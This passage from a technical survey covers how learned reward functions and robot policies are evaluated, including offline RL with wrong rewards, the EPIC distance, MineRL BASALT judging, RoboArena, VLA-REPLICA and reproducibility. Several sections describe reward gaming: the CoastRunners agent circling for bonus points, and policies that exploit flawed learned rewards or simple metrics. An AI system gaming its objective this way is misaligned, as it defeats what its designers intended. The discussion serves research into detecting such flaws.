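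On CartPole, the pole stayed balanced for 23 of 200 steps in the random data and for 111 under the learned policy. Counter-clockwise spinning rose from 72 steps to 190. A policy trained on zero reward would copy the random data and presumably stay near 23 and 72 steps, so it is hard to succeed on these tasks without a useful reward.

### Why pessimism can rescue a wrong reward

Copying can't explain every success with a wrong reward, since some of these policies outperform the behavior in the data. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trace the effect to pessimism. Offline algorithms can't test actions, so most assume low returns from actions and states missing from the data. Training therefore favors policies that stay within the data for the rest of the episode, not just the next step.

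In effect, the algorithm solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{c} \le 0.$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward it receives, whether or not that reward is correct, and $V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}$ is the expected discounted sum of that reward under policy $\pi$. The cost $c$ is 1 for every state-action pair missing from the data and 0 for the rest. If every policy that meets the constraint is good at the real task, it hardly matters which of them scores highest under $\tilde r$.

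Li and colleagues illustrate this with a grid containing a key and some lava. Recordings stop when the agent touches lava, whereas an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. Suppose episodes last 10 steps, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the algorithm assumes −1 for each step without data. With the reward set to zero, reaching the key and staying there is worth 0. Touching lava after three steps is worth −7, because the other seven steps have no data. In the experiment, the pessimistic algorithm learned the same successful policy from zero, random and negated rewards, while behavioural cloning failed.

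They then trained about 16,000 agents on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 Meta-World tasks, using five algorithms and the same three wrong rewards. The results depended heavily on the data:

- **Longer episodes are better.** On hopper-medium and walker2d-medium, the two algorithms with provable pessimism generally learned good policies from wrong rewards, and in a few cases these beat policies trained on the true reward.
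- **The data come from an expert.** All five algorithms reached expert level on the expert data for Walker and HalfCheetah, because staying near the data means acting like the expert. This is much stronger support for Shin and colleagues' claim than their own results.
- **The behaviour is varied.** On the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker, wrong rewards generally did worse than the true one, because a policy can stay near such data in many ways, some of them bad.
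- **All episodes are equally long.** On HalfCheetah's other datasets, wrong rewards mostly did no better than copying.

The Meta-World data was also biased towards success, because failed attempts stopped after 500 steps, while successful ones ended with a signal that made them look as if they could continue forever. Li and colleagues tested each policy on 50 new goals. The two provably pessimistic algorithms, trained with any of the wrong rewards, generally matched or beat behavioural cloning. Cloning was a strong baseline on many of these tasks and sometimes beat offline reinforcement learning with the true reward.

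The two studies disagree about hopper-medium-replay, where Shin and colleagues found a constant reward as good as the true one, probably because they used different algorithms. AWR stays close to copying the data and gains little from any reward on this dataset, whereas other algorithms can use the true reward to perform better. The trivial-reward control therefore has to use the same policy-training algorithm as the main experiment.

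The survival instinct can help practitioners, because a robot may learn safe behaviour from carefully filtered data even if its reward is poor. But it confounds a benchmark of reward learning, because it lets a method succeed without a good reward.

### The worst wrong reward or the best one

Li and colleagues propose a number for how much a dataset helps wrong rewards. If $J^\star$ is the best achievable return and the other terms are the true returns of policies trained on wrong rewards, then

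$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^\star}{\max\{J^\star - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\, 0\}}.$$

If $J^\star$ is 100 and the worst of the three policies earns 60, the bias is 2.5. If the worst earns 95, the bias is 20.

This formula takes the worst of the three wrong rewards, which makes sense for someone who wants to know how safe it is to get the reward wrong. It is the wrong choice for screening a benchmark, where a single trivial reward that solves the task is enough to spoil the test. The wrong-reward runs by Yang and colleagues on Meta-World show the difference:

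| Task | Zero | Random | Negated | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 59.1 |
| soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
| push-wall | 81.9 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 102.2 |
| disassemble | 9.3 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 26.6 |

With $J^\star = 100$, push has a bias of only 1.05 because the negated reward fails there, yet a zero reward scores within two points of the learned reward. On soccer, the reversed true reward does almost as well as the learned reward. Benchmark builders should instead compare the learned reward with the best trivial reward, as Shin and colleagues' loss formula does, and report the results for all of them.

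### Datasets that wrong rewards cannot solve

Some later researchers responded by replacing the data. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) did not use D4RL because policies can do well there with wrong rewards. They collected new datasets in Meta-World and DeepMind's Control Suite. The main ones, again called medium-replay, contain the varied experience an agent gathered while learning. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the survival instinct helped least on this kind of data.

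Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reuse these datasets to test their method, APPO, citing as a reason that they can't be solved with random or constant rewards. The table shows success rates in percent with 500 simulated labels. The simple baseline fits an ordinary reward network and then trains a policy with IQL. LiRE, from Choi and colleagues, builds ranked lists of clips instead of separate pairs.

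| Task | True reward | Simple baseline | LiRE | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| button-press-topdown | 88.3 | 9.6 | 67.2 | 53.5 |
| box-close | 93.4 | 10.3 | 51.5 | 18.2 |
| sweep | 98.3 | 79.8 | 77.5 | 26.8 |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 56.3 | 0.1 | 79.1 | 64.3 |
| drawer-open | 100.0 | 98.1 | 99.4 | 87.7 |

These data separate methods much better than most of D4RL does. They also changed the apparent ranking. Choi and colleagues found that existing methods rarely beat the simple baseline, though several are more elaborate. Small gaps should still be read with caution, because when Kang and Oh ran the simple baseline themselves, it scored 29.1 on box-close instead of 10.3.

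Neither paper's main results table includes a row for zero reward. Since the outcome of the control depends on the algorithm as well as the data, each new method should repeat it. It costs as many runs as one more baseline, and the pattern of results can locate a problem:

| True reward | Best trivial reward | Learned reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Poor | Good | The learned reward contains what the task needs |
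| Good | Good | Good | The data or the environment gives the task away |
| Good | Poor | Poor | The learned reward is wrong or hard to optimise |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | Policy training fails, so the task can't test rewards |
| Poor | Poor | Good | The learned reward is easier to learn from than the true one |

On button-press-topdown-wall, both LiRE and APPO beat the policy trained on the true reward. APPO also trains its policy differently, so its advantage may not come from the reward. LiRE uses the same policy-training algorithm as the true-reward policy, so its advantage suggests that the learned reward made the difference.

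### Four ways to score a learned reward

The trivial-reward control shows whether the reward matters on a task, but not whether it is right. Four other measurements bear on that question:

| Measurement | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Return of a policy trained on the reward | Training runs and a programmed reward | A wrong reward on a task that gives the answer away |
| Return of a fresh policy in a changed environment | The same, plus an altered environment | Nothing obvious, but it may blame the reward for a failure of policy training |
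| Accuracy on held-out preferences | Labels kept out of training | Errors on behaviour that no stored clip shows |
| Distance from the true reward, such as EPIC | A programmed reward and a sample of transitions | Errors on rare transitions that decide the outcome |

Most papers report the return, which is also what a user of the finished policy cares about. But the return depends on both the quality of the learned reward and the quality of the policy training. In online preference learning, it also depends on earlier versions of the reward, because the reward changes many times while the policy trains. A robot may have learned to stand up from an early version, and the final version may only be good enough to keep it walking.

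Training a new policy from scratch on only the final reward removes this help. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) studies rewards that fail this test and argues for more evaluations based on retraining. Experimenters should retrain first in the original environment and then in a changed one, as Fu and colleagues did with Ant. If the new policy fails in both, the change in environment does not explain the failure. A policy trained on the true reward in the changed environment shows how much success is possible there.

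Held-out accuracy takes far less work to measure, since it is just how often the reward model picks the clip that the rater preferred. If raters mislabel 15% of the pairs, even the true reward would score about 85%, and a model with 95% accuracy would probably have learned the raters' mistakes. With 200 test pairs and 85% accuracy, the sampling error is about five percentage points either way, so detecting small differences between reward models requires many more labels.

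### EPIC on two squares

A direct comparison of two reward functions has to ignore differences that don't affect behaviour. Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), makes such a comparison without training a policy.

Take a world with a left square and a right square, where an agent can stay or move at each step. The true reward is 1 for ending a step on the right and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5. Now add the shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, with $\Phi = 4$ on the right and 0 on the left. The third column shows the result:

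| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both | Reward for moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Left to right | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Right to left | 0 | −4 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Right to right | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The best policy under the shaped reward is still to go right and stay there, even though the agent gets a reward of $-1$ for every step it stays on the goal. Staying on the right forever is worth $-1/(1-0.5) = -2$, while leaving and coming back is worth at most $-4 + 0.5 \times 2 = -3$. From the left, going right and staying there is worth $3 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 2$, while staying on the left is worth 0.

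A plain correlation between the second and third columns is only 0.6. EPIC calculates the distance in three steps.

First, the experimenter chooses a sample of transitions for comparing the rewards, and a distribution for drawing random states and actions. Here, the four steps are equally likely, and so are the two squares.

Second, the program converts each reward to a canonical form that removes any shaping:

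$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\right],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are random draws. Under the shaped reward, a step from the left to a random square earns 1.5 on average, a step from the right earns −2.5, and the overall average is −0.5. The step from left to right therefore becomes

$$3 + 0.5 \times (-2.5) - 1.5 - 0.5 \times (-0.5) = 0.5.$$

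The true reward also gives 0.5 for this step, and the two canonical forms agree on the other three. The last term of the formula is the same for every transition. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) notes that programmers can leave it out because constants don't affect the next calculation.

Third, the program calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical forms and turns it into a distance:

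$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The true and shaped rewards have $\rho = 1$ and a distance of 0. Negating the true reward gives $\rho = -1$ and a distance of 1. The reward in the last column of the table is given for moving in either direction, which would train the agent to go back and forth. The canonical forms of this reward and the true reward have a correlation of 0, so the distance is 0.71. This is a useful reference point because random noise would also score about 0.71. A learned reward at a distance of 0.6 has a correlation of only 0.28 with the true reward after both are put in canonical form.

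Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the distance either. Because different rewards can be at distance 0, EPIC is a pseudometric, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes as the right tool for recognising rewards that are equivalent despite different numbers. But the EarlyTerm tasks showed that adding a constant is harmless only if the agent can't decide when the episode ends. EPIC can't compare the rewards of those two tasks, because each reward is constant and correlation is undefined for constant values.

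### Where EPIC can mislead

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* reports that the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted the return of policies trained on the learned reward, even in environments not used for learning it. It also proves that this distance bounds how much return such a policy can lose. These results are good reasons to report EPIC alongside the return, though two later papers describe important limits.

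The canonical form needs rewards for steps from a given state to a random one. All such steps are possible in the two-square world, but on the NoisyObs grid they include impossible jumps, such as from one corner to the opposite one. A learned reward has not been trained on such jumps, so the values it gives them may be meaningless. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) makes this criticism and proposes a comparison that accounts for the environment's dynamics. The problem should be worst for neural networks with image inputs, which can respond erratically to unfamiliar combinations.

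*STARC* (2023) proves that EPIC and similar distances are not "sound", meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. Suppose two rewards have the same enormous values on steps that can never happen and opposite values on the steps that can. The shared values dominate the correlation, so the distance is close to 0, but the best policy for one reward is the worst for the other. The earlier proof still holds, but its guarantee scales with the size of the whole reward function, including parts that never affect the agent, so it can be too loose to be useful.

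How much this matters for ordinary learned rewards has to be tested. A cautious experimenter would calculate EPIC on at least two samples, such as random behaviour and expert behaviour, and check whether the reward models rank the same on both. If the ranking changes, the models are accurate in different situations, and only retraining a policy can show which errors matter. EPIC also requires the true reward, so it can't be used on tasks whose reward nobody can program.

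### Rewards that predict preferences and train bad policies

A reward model can predict held-out preferences accurately and still work poorly for training. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that, on several benchmark tasks, learned rewards had very low error on test preferences but policies trained on them did poorly. The problem was worse when irrelevant features correlated with success, when the labels contained errors, and when observations left out part of the state.

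Suppose a robot arm is meant to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. In every good clip the arm slows down at the end because it has arrived, and in every bad clip it is still moving. The reward model can fit all the labels by rewarding low speed. It will also get all the held-out pairs right, because they come from the same recordings. A policy trained on this reward then learns to get the maximum reward by never moving.

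Tien and colleagues observed that optimisation generally drives the policy away from the behaviour on which the reward model was trained, towards behaviour with high learned reward and low true reward. Revealing this fault requires test pairs in which the irrelevant feature and the true cause imply different preferences, because adding more pairs of the existing kind would not expose it.

The policy is a good source of such pairs. After training, the experimenter can pair its clips with clips from the original data, label the new pairs and recalculate the accuracy. If accuracy falls from 95% on stored pairs to 55% on new ones, the policy has probably found a flaw in the reward. The risk of such flaws is also a reason to keep asking for labels during training, as Christiano and colleagues found with Pong.

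Pessimistic offline training may hide causal confusion. In the spoon example, an offline policy would stay close to the recordings, and if nearly all of them showed the arm moving towards the mouth, it might feed the person correctly despite the faulty reward. The same reward would fail in online training, where the policy can keep the arm still. A good offline score is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimise without keeping the policy close to the recordings. To support that claim, an experimenter should train a fresh policy online and record the learned and true returns throughout. A learned return that keeps rising while the true return falls is the clearest sign that the learned reward is wrong.

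The same question about static tests applies to reward models for language systems, which read a prompt and an answer and return a score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mainly tests whether a reward model gives the best of four answers the highest score, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. It uses new prompts written by people, and models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench. The scores correlated strongly with performance when the reward model chose the best of several answers from a fixed language model. They predicted the results of reinforcement learning less reliably, because a high-scoring reward model could still give poor results if it came from a different base model than the policy. This fits the pattern in robotics, since training moves the policy towards answers that the test may not cover, while choosing among a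 fixed model's answers leaves its behaviour unchanged. Static tests are useful for shortlisting reward models, but the final choice should depend on training runs with the policy that will use them.

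## Scoring tasks that have no programmed reward

Most of these checks compare the learned reward with a programmed one, so they limit a benchmark to goals that its designers could express in code. In the video game Minecraft, for example, a program can detect water flowing down a mountain but can hardly assess whether a picture of the waterfall is beautiful.

Even a written goal may be the wrong one. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) cite the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which an agent kept circling to collect bonus points and never finished the race. They add that agents driven only by curiosity tend to score well in Atari games, because the way those games end reveals the goal. They prefer Minecraft because people pursue so many goals in it that the game doesn't reveal which one the designers have in mind.

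### Four Minecraft tasks stated in words

Their competition, MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks), ran in 2021 and 2022 with the same four tasks:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Time limit | Average human demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a natural cave without digging down to it | 3 minutes | 60 seconds |
| MakeWaterfall | Build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes | 84 seconds |
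| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen beside a village house and lure in two animals of one kind | 5 minutes | 119 seconds |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the style of the village without damaging the village | 12 minutes | 391 seconds |

The organisers supplied recordings of people doing each task. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) gives the total for 2022 as over 600 hours. The later dataset paper, *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023), gives 361 hours, which fits its count of 26 million frames at 20 per second. It counts 95% of the episodes as successes, based only on whether the player ended them deliberately. In 67 cave episodes, the player found a cave but kept exploring, which would teach a cloned policy not to stop.

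The rules allowed hand-written rewards, but teams could not take any information from the simulator beyond what the environment provides. For example, a team could not read from the simulator whether the agent was in a village and reward it for that, even if the finished agent used only images. Within limits on computation and human feedback, teams could otherwise use any method, including scripts.

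### From votes to ratings

The organisers ran every agent in the same set of test worlds and recorded videos. A judge watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world, then chose the better one or called a draw. In 2022 the judges also answered specific questions, such as which player seemed more human, and explained their choice in writing.

The organisers turned these votes into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for video-game players. It describes each agent's skill by a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. It also assumes that an agent's performance varies from match to match with a standard deviation $b$. Leaving draws aside, agent $i$ beats agent $j$ with probability

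$$F\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{c}\right), \qquad c=\sqrt{2b^2+\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2},$$

where $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution. After a match, the winner's mean rises by $\sigma^2 v/c$ and the loser's falls by the same formula with its own $\sigma$. The factor $v$ is larger when the result is more surprising.

Suppose that agents A, B and C start at TrueSkill's usual values, with a mean of 25, $\sigma = 8.33$ and $b = 4.17$. A beats B, and then B beats C:

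| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.0 ± 8.3 | 25.0 ± 8.3 | 25.0 ± 8.3 |
| After A beats B | 29.2 ± 7.2 | 20.8 ± 7.2 | 25.0 ± 8.3 |
| After B beats C | 29.2 ± 7.2 | 25.0 ± 6.3 | 19.3 ± 6.9 |

A and C have never met, but the formula gives A an 80% chance of winning. The ranking is still very uncertain, with only a 67% chance that A is better than B. The order of the matches also affects the ratings. If B had beaten C first, A would have finished at 30.7, because it would have beaten a higher-rated opponent. This effect should shrink as the number of matches grows.

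### How many comparisons it takes

The table uses a simple count of wins to show how quickly the cost grows as the better agent's lead shrinks. It gives the number of decisive votes at which the 95% margin of error equals that agent's lead over 50%. The other columns use figures from the 2022 competition, in which 44% of votes on the two building tasks were draws and each valid vote cost about $4.87.

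| Better agent's share of decisive votes | Decisive votes | All votes, with 44% draws | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21 | 38 | $185 |
| 60% | 93 | 166 | $808 |
| 55% | 381 | 680 | $3,312 |

Even with this many votes, an experiment would miss the difference about half the time. The 2022 judges gave 3,049 valid votes on 17 agents, which form 136 pairs, so each pair received an average of only 5.6 votes on each task. TrueSkill partly compensates by using results against common opponents, and the organisers chose the pairs that would reduce its uncertainty most. Agents of similar quality would still be hard to tell apart.

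### What won in 2021 and 2022

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 300 people registered in 2021 and ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. The 2022 competition had 446 participants in 63 teams. The table gives the prize winners' average scores. The 2022 methods all used VPT, a model that OpenAI had trained on videos of people playing Minecraft.

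| Year | Team | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | KAIROS | Scripted subtasks, an image classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images, and cloned navigation | 0.67 |
| 2021 | obsidian | Imitation learning alone, with a network that remembers earlier steps | 0.61 |
| 2021 | NotYourRL | Imitation learning, after the team dropped its learned reward | 0.55 |
| 2022 | GoUp | Scripts, object detectors and a fine-tuned VPT model | 0.73 |
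| 2022 | UniTeam | Finding the most similar moment in the demonstrations and copying its actions | 0.13 |
| 2022 | voggite | Behavioural cloning with extra weight on rare actions, plus some hand-coded rules | 0.06 |

To combine the tasks, the organisers converted each TrueSkill mean $x$ to

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - m}{\max(s, 1)},$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation across the agents on that task. The minimum of 1 stops tiny differences from looking large when all the agents do about equally well. These scores describe an agent's position in its own group, so GoUp's 0.73 is not evidence of progress over the 0.67 of KAIROS.

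The 2021 order is also uncertain. KAIROS won because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task, and it averaged slightly below zero on the other three. The standard deviation that TrueSkill estimated for a submission's score on one task was about 0.7. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, the difference between two averages has a standard deviation of about 0.5. The top three are within 0.12 of each other, and Shah and colleagues accept that another evaluation might change their order. They consider the lead over the other teams large, but the 0.50 gap between third and fourth place is only about one standard deviation. On the house task, all 11 entries scored between −0.12 and 0.18, so their order on that task means little.

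In 2022 the organisers also compared the entries with two expert players and an agent that acted at random. The players scored 2.17 and 2.43, the random agent −1.35 and the behavioural cloning baseline −0.32. Milani and colleagues give GoUp's score as 2.09 in their text but 0.73 in their leaderboard, and 0.73 is the average of its four task scores. They also say that 11 teams beat the baselines, but three of the 11 on the leaderboard scored below the cloning baseline. By the leaderboard scores, both players were far ahead of every program. These results are from 2022 and don't show what current agents can do.

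BASALT was meant to promote learning from human feedback, yet a partly scripted agent won both times. GoUp built its houses with hard-coded routines for pillars, walls and doors. A goal that is hard to express as a reward can thus be fairly easy to script. KAIROS returned in 2022 with a method that learned from demonstrations and human preferences. It won a research prize but scored −0.36, slightly below the cloning baseline. The leaderboard ranks agents, so a benchmark meant to rank learning methods would need a separate category without scripts.

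A reward model can predict preferences accurately and still fail to improve a policy. NotYourRL's reward model picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on that reward brought no visible improvement. The team had run out of time to ask people for preferences and used fixed rules instead, such as preferring any human clip to any clip from the agent, so the model may simply have learned to distinguish human clips from the agent's.

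### What the BASALT dataset added

*BEDD*, the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, turned the competition into a benchmark that anyone can run. It contains the demonstrations, the 3,049 votes with their justifications, the videos, and software for collecting more votes. Its test rules allow agents to see only images, forbid changes to the environments, and require human judges to decide the final result.

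A researcher with a new agent can compare it with the 17 stored agents without paying for all the votes again. The original votes cost $14,849 and took 65 workers about 273 hours. Each agent appeared in about 359 comparisons, so judging a new agent as thoroughly would cost roughly $1,750, far more than the $100 per submission that the organisers expected in 2021. The test worlds are now public, so a developer could tune a script to them.

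The specific questions are probably the most useful addition. GoUp created waterfalls almost as reliably as people did, but judges rated its choice of location and its pictures much lower. A pass-or-fail test for flowing water would not have shown this difference. Milani and colleagues also suggest using the random agent to check the answers, since it should do badly on everything except avoiding harm to the village.

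### When judges disagree

Draws made up 80% of votes in 2021 but only 28% to 44% in 2022, depending on the task. Agents had improved, but the organisers had also replaced a small group of contractors with workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site, so the cause of the drop is unclear. A draw doesn't necessarily mean judges disagree. To measure disagreement, a benchmark has to show the same pair of videos to several people.

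The organisers threw out 417 answers, about 12%, mostly because their justifications were copied or irrelevant. Uni-RLHF filtered its crowd labels more strictly, by comparing them with expert answers. That comparison would be risky here because people can reasonably disagree about which waterfall is prettier, so it would remove real differences in taste along with careless work.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that judges may give too much weight to unimportant features. In a competition this matters little, since teams try to please the judges. Anyone who wants a useful robot would also have to check whether the judges' votes reflect how useful it is.

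### RoboArena: letting each laboratory choose its tasks

Minecraft starts every agent in exactly the same world. With a physical robot, someone has to reset the scene after each attempt, for example by putting the bread back on the table, and the set-up differs between laboratories. *VLA-REPLICA* copies one set-up exactly, while RoboArena evaluates robots across different set-ups.

*RoboArena* (2025) describes a network of evaluators who compare pairs of general-purpose robot policies on varied tasks in varied places. The system combines the evaluators' preferences into a ranking.

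Comparing policies in pairs matters because laboratories differ in difficulty. Suppose policy X succeeds 90% of the time in an easy laboratory and 40% in a hard one, while policy Y succeeds 80% and 30%. If most tests of X take place in the hard laboratory and most tests of Y in the easy one, Y gets the higher average despite being worse in both. Having each evaluator try both policies on the same task prevents this.

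*RoboArena* compared seven policies in more than 600 pairwise episodes and reports a more accurate ranking than conventional centralised evaluation gives. If each episode is one comparison, each of the 21 possible pairs was compared about 29 times on average. The sampling error on a single pair's win rate is then about 18 percentage points either way, so the evidence for the overall order is much better than the evidence for the order of policies that perform similarly. An outsider also can't repeat a particular test exactly.

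### VLA-REPLICA: the same test at a second site

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-REPLICA*, instead try to make every copy of a test alike. Their set-up costs about $1,050 and consists of a small robot arm, two cameras, a photographer's light box and a set of household objects. The user places the objects by lining up the live camera picture with a reference image. A calibration step converts a policy's commands into each arm's motor positions.

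The benchmark has ten familiar tasks, such as folding a towel, with 50 demonstrations each. Eight of them also have versions with new colours, new shapes or a different number of repetitions. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 54% of trials on the familiar tasks and 35% on the changed versions. It succeeded on about 86% of the altered LIBERO tasks in simulation, though the robot and training data were different.

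A person new to the benchmark then built a copy at another location, and Huang and colleagues re-ran four policies on five familiar and three changed tasks. The table gives success rates:

| Policy | Familiar, original site | Familiar, second site | Changed, original site | Changed, second site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| SmolVLA | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| π0 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
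| π0.5 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The policies rank in the same order at both sites, which is encouraging. However, each site's averages come from 100 trials on familiar tasks and 60 on changed ones, so the sampling error on the difference between sites is about 14 percentage points for familiar tasks and 18 for changed ones. This experiment could therefore miss a difference of several points between the sites.

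Huang and colleagues left out the tasks with low success rates at the original site. This makes the test harder in one respect, because tasks that fail at every site would have produced perfect agreement. But it also excludes tasks such as stacking blocks, where a slightly wrong grip makes the block slip and small differences in camera angle or calibration would probably matter most. Choosing the highest-scoring tasks also tends to pick lucky results, which may explain part of the small drop on the changed tasks.

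### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

Real trials are slow, so most studies run only 20 to 40 per policy. Simulated trials are cheap but may be biased. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine the two by running some scenes both ways. In its simplest form, their estimate of the real success rate is

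$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f_i).$$

The first term is the average over $N$ simulated trials. The second is the average difference between the real result $y_i$ and the simulated result $f_i$ in the $n$ scenes that have both.

Suppose that a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 40 other scenes, it succeeds 30 times in simulation and 24 times on the robot. The average difference is $(24-30)/40 = -0.15$, so the corrected estimate of its success rate on the robot is 65%. The real trials alone would have given 60%, but these 40 scenes were harder than average in simulation, where the policy succeeded in 75% of them.

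The second term removes any constant bias in the simulator. The estimate's precision depends on how often the simulated and real results disagree in the same scene. If they disagree in 8 of the 40 scenes, the standard error falls from 7.7 percentage points to 6.8. Reaching 6.8 with real trials alone would take about 52 of them. If the results disagree in 14 scenes, the estimate is less precise than one from the 40 real trials alone.

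Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer hardware trials in their experiments with two policies. They also report a case where the simulator was too inaccurate to help. The guarantee assumes that the scenes are a random sample of the conditions the experimenter cares about, so it doesn't cover a kitchen unlike any in the sample. The saving is useful but modest, and building a matching simulated scene for every real one also takes work.

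### What to buy with a limited budget

| Approach | What it captures best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| BASALT | Goals that only people can judge | Many votes per agent, and a simulated world |
| RoboArena | Varied real settings | Nobody can repeat a given test exactly |
| *VLA-REPLICA* | The same physical test in different places | A narrow set of tasks with clear success criteria |
| Paired real and simulated trials | A more precise success rate for the same number of real trials | Requires a fairly accurate simulator |

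A laboratory testing whether a change improved its robot needs repeatability most, so a fixed set-up like *VLA-REPLICA* suits it well. Varied settings and independent evaluators add noise, but they are worth using to test a claim that a policy is useful to people outside the laboratory. Human preference votes are worth the effort of collecting mainly when success is a matter of degree or taste. For a task like pressing a button, a judge could just record whether the robot succeeded.

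### Replacing human judges with models

Milani and colleagues propose training automated judges on their stored votes, but only to give quick feedback during development; people would still do the final evaluation. They warn against using simple measurements, such as the number of blocks an agent places, as targets, because agents can easily exploit them.

Badithela and colleagues point to AutoEval, a system in which fine-tuned models reset the scene and decide whether a robot's attempt succeeded. It covers only four tasks, according to Huang and colleagues, and deciding whether an attempt succeeded is easier than judging style. Few benchmarks test the ability to judge success. Of the 64 that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, only three explicitly assess whether an agent can verify the outcome of its actions.

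An automated judge is in effect a learned reward, so it can fail in the same ways, especially on new agents. A fair test would exclude all videos from several agents during training, then compare the judge's votes with people's votes on those agents. A sensible standard for the judge would be how often two people agree on the same videos.

The formula for correcting a simulator would also work for a model used as a judge. Suppose the model picks agent A over agent B in 70% of 500 pairs of videos. In 50 other random pairs, the model picks A 68% of the time and people pick A 56% of the time. The corrected estimate is $0.70 + (0.56 - 0.68) = 0.58$, so most of A's apparent lead came from the model's bias.

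## Running baselines and reporting results that others can reproduce

Other researchers can build on a score only if they know how to reproduce it. The work has seven steps, roughly in this order: fixing the software versions, obtaining or training an expert, setting the budgets for feedback and tuning, running the baselines, repeating every run with new random seeds, combining the scores, and publishing everything needed to repeat the experiment. The early steps deserve the most care because a different task version or expert changes every later result.

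The 2022 results for the imitation library make a good worked example, since Gleave and colleagues report the returns of the random policy and the expert along with those of each method. On Ant, GAIL's return of 2,126 becomes

$$\frac{2126-(-356)}{2408-(-356)} = 0.90,$$

and the same calculation gives the other normalised scores:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
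| GAIL | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AIRL | 0.09 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| BC | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| DAgger | 0.97 | 1.19 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Most methods come close to the expert on most tasks. But AIRL fails on Ant and Walker, and DAgger, which can query the expert during training, does far worse than behavioral cloning on Hopper.

### Task versions

*OpenAI Gym* (2016) explains that Gym's tasks have version numbers because results from before and after a change to a task are not comparable. Gymnasium keeps this convention, and any change to a task's behaviour should raise its number (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024). The number helps only if papers report it, and *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) notes that many do not.

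For the simulated robots, Gymnasium's documentation describes which versions are comparable:

| Versions | Comparable results? |
|---|---|
| v2 and v3 | Yes, with the same settings |
| v3 and v4 | Yes, except on Ant and Humanoid |
| v4 and v5 | Only on some tasks, including HalfCheetah and Swimmer |

Ant changed even without a new version number. In v2 and v3, the agent observes 111 numbers, of which 84 describe contact forces. With newer releases of mujoco-py, the software that connects Gym to the physics simulator, these forces were always zero. Users pointed out in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, a bug report on GitHub, that this also changed the reward. In *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, JamesKCS (2022) describes running 10 million random steps without seeing a non-zero force. Two laboratories that report results on "Ant-v2" may therefore have used different rewards.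 Version 4 leaves the forces out, which reduces the observation to 27 numbers, according to EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*.

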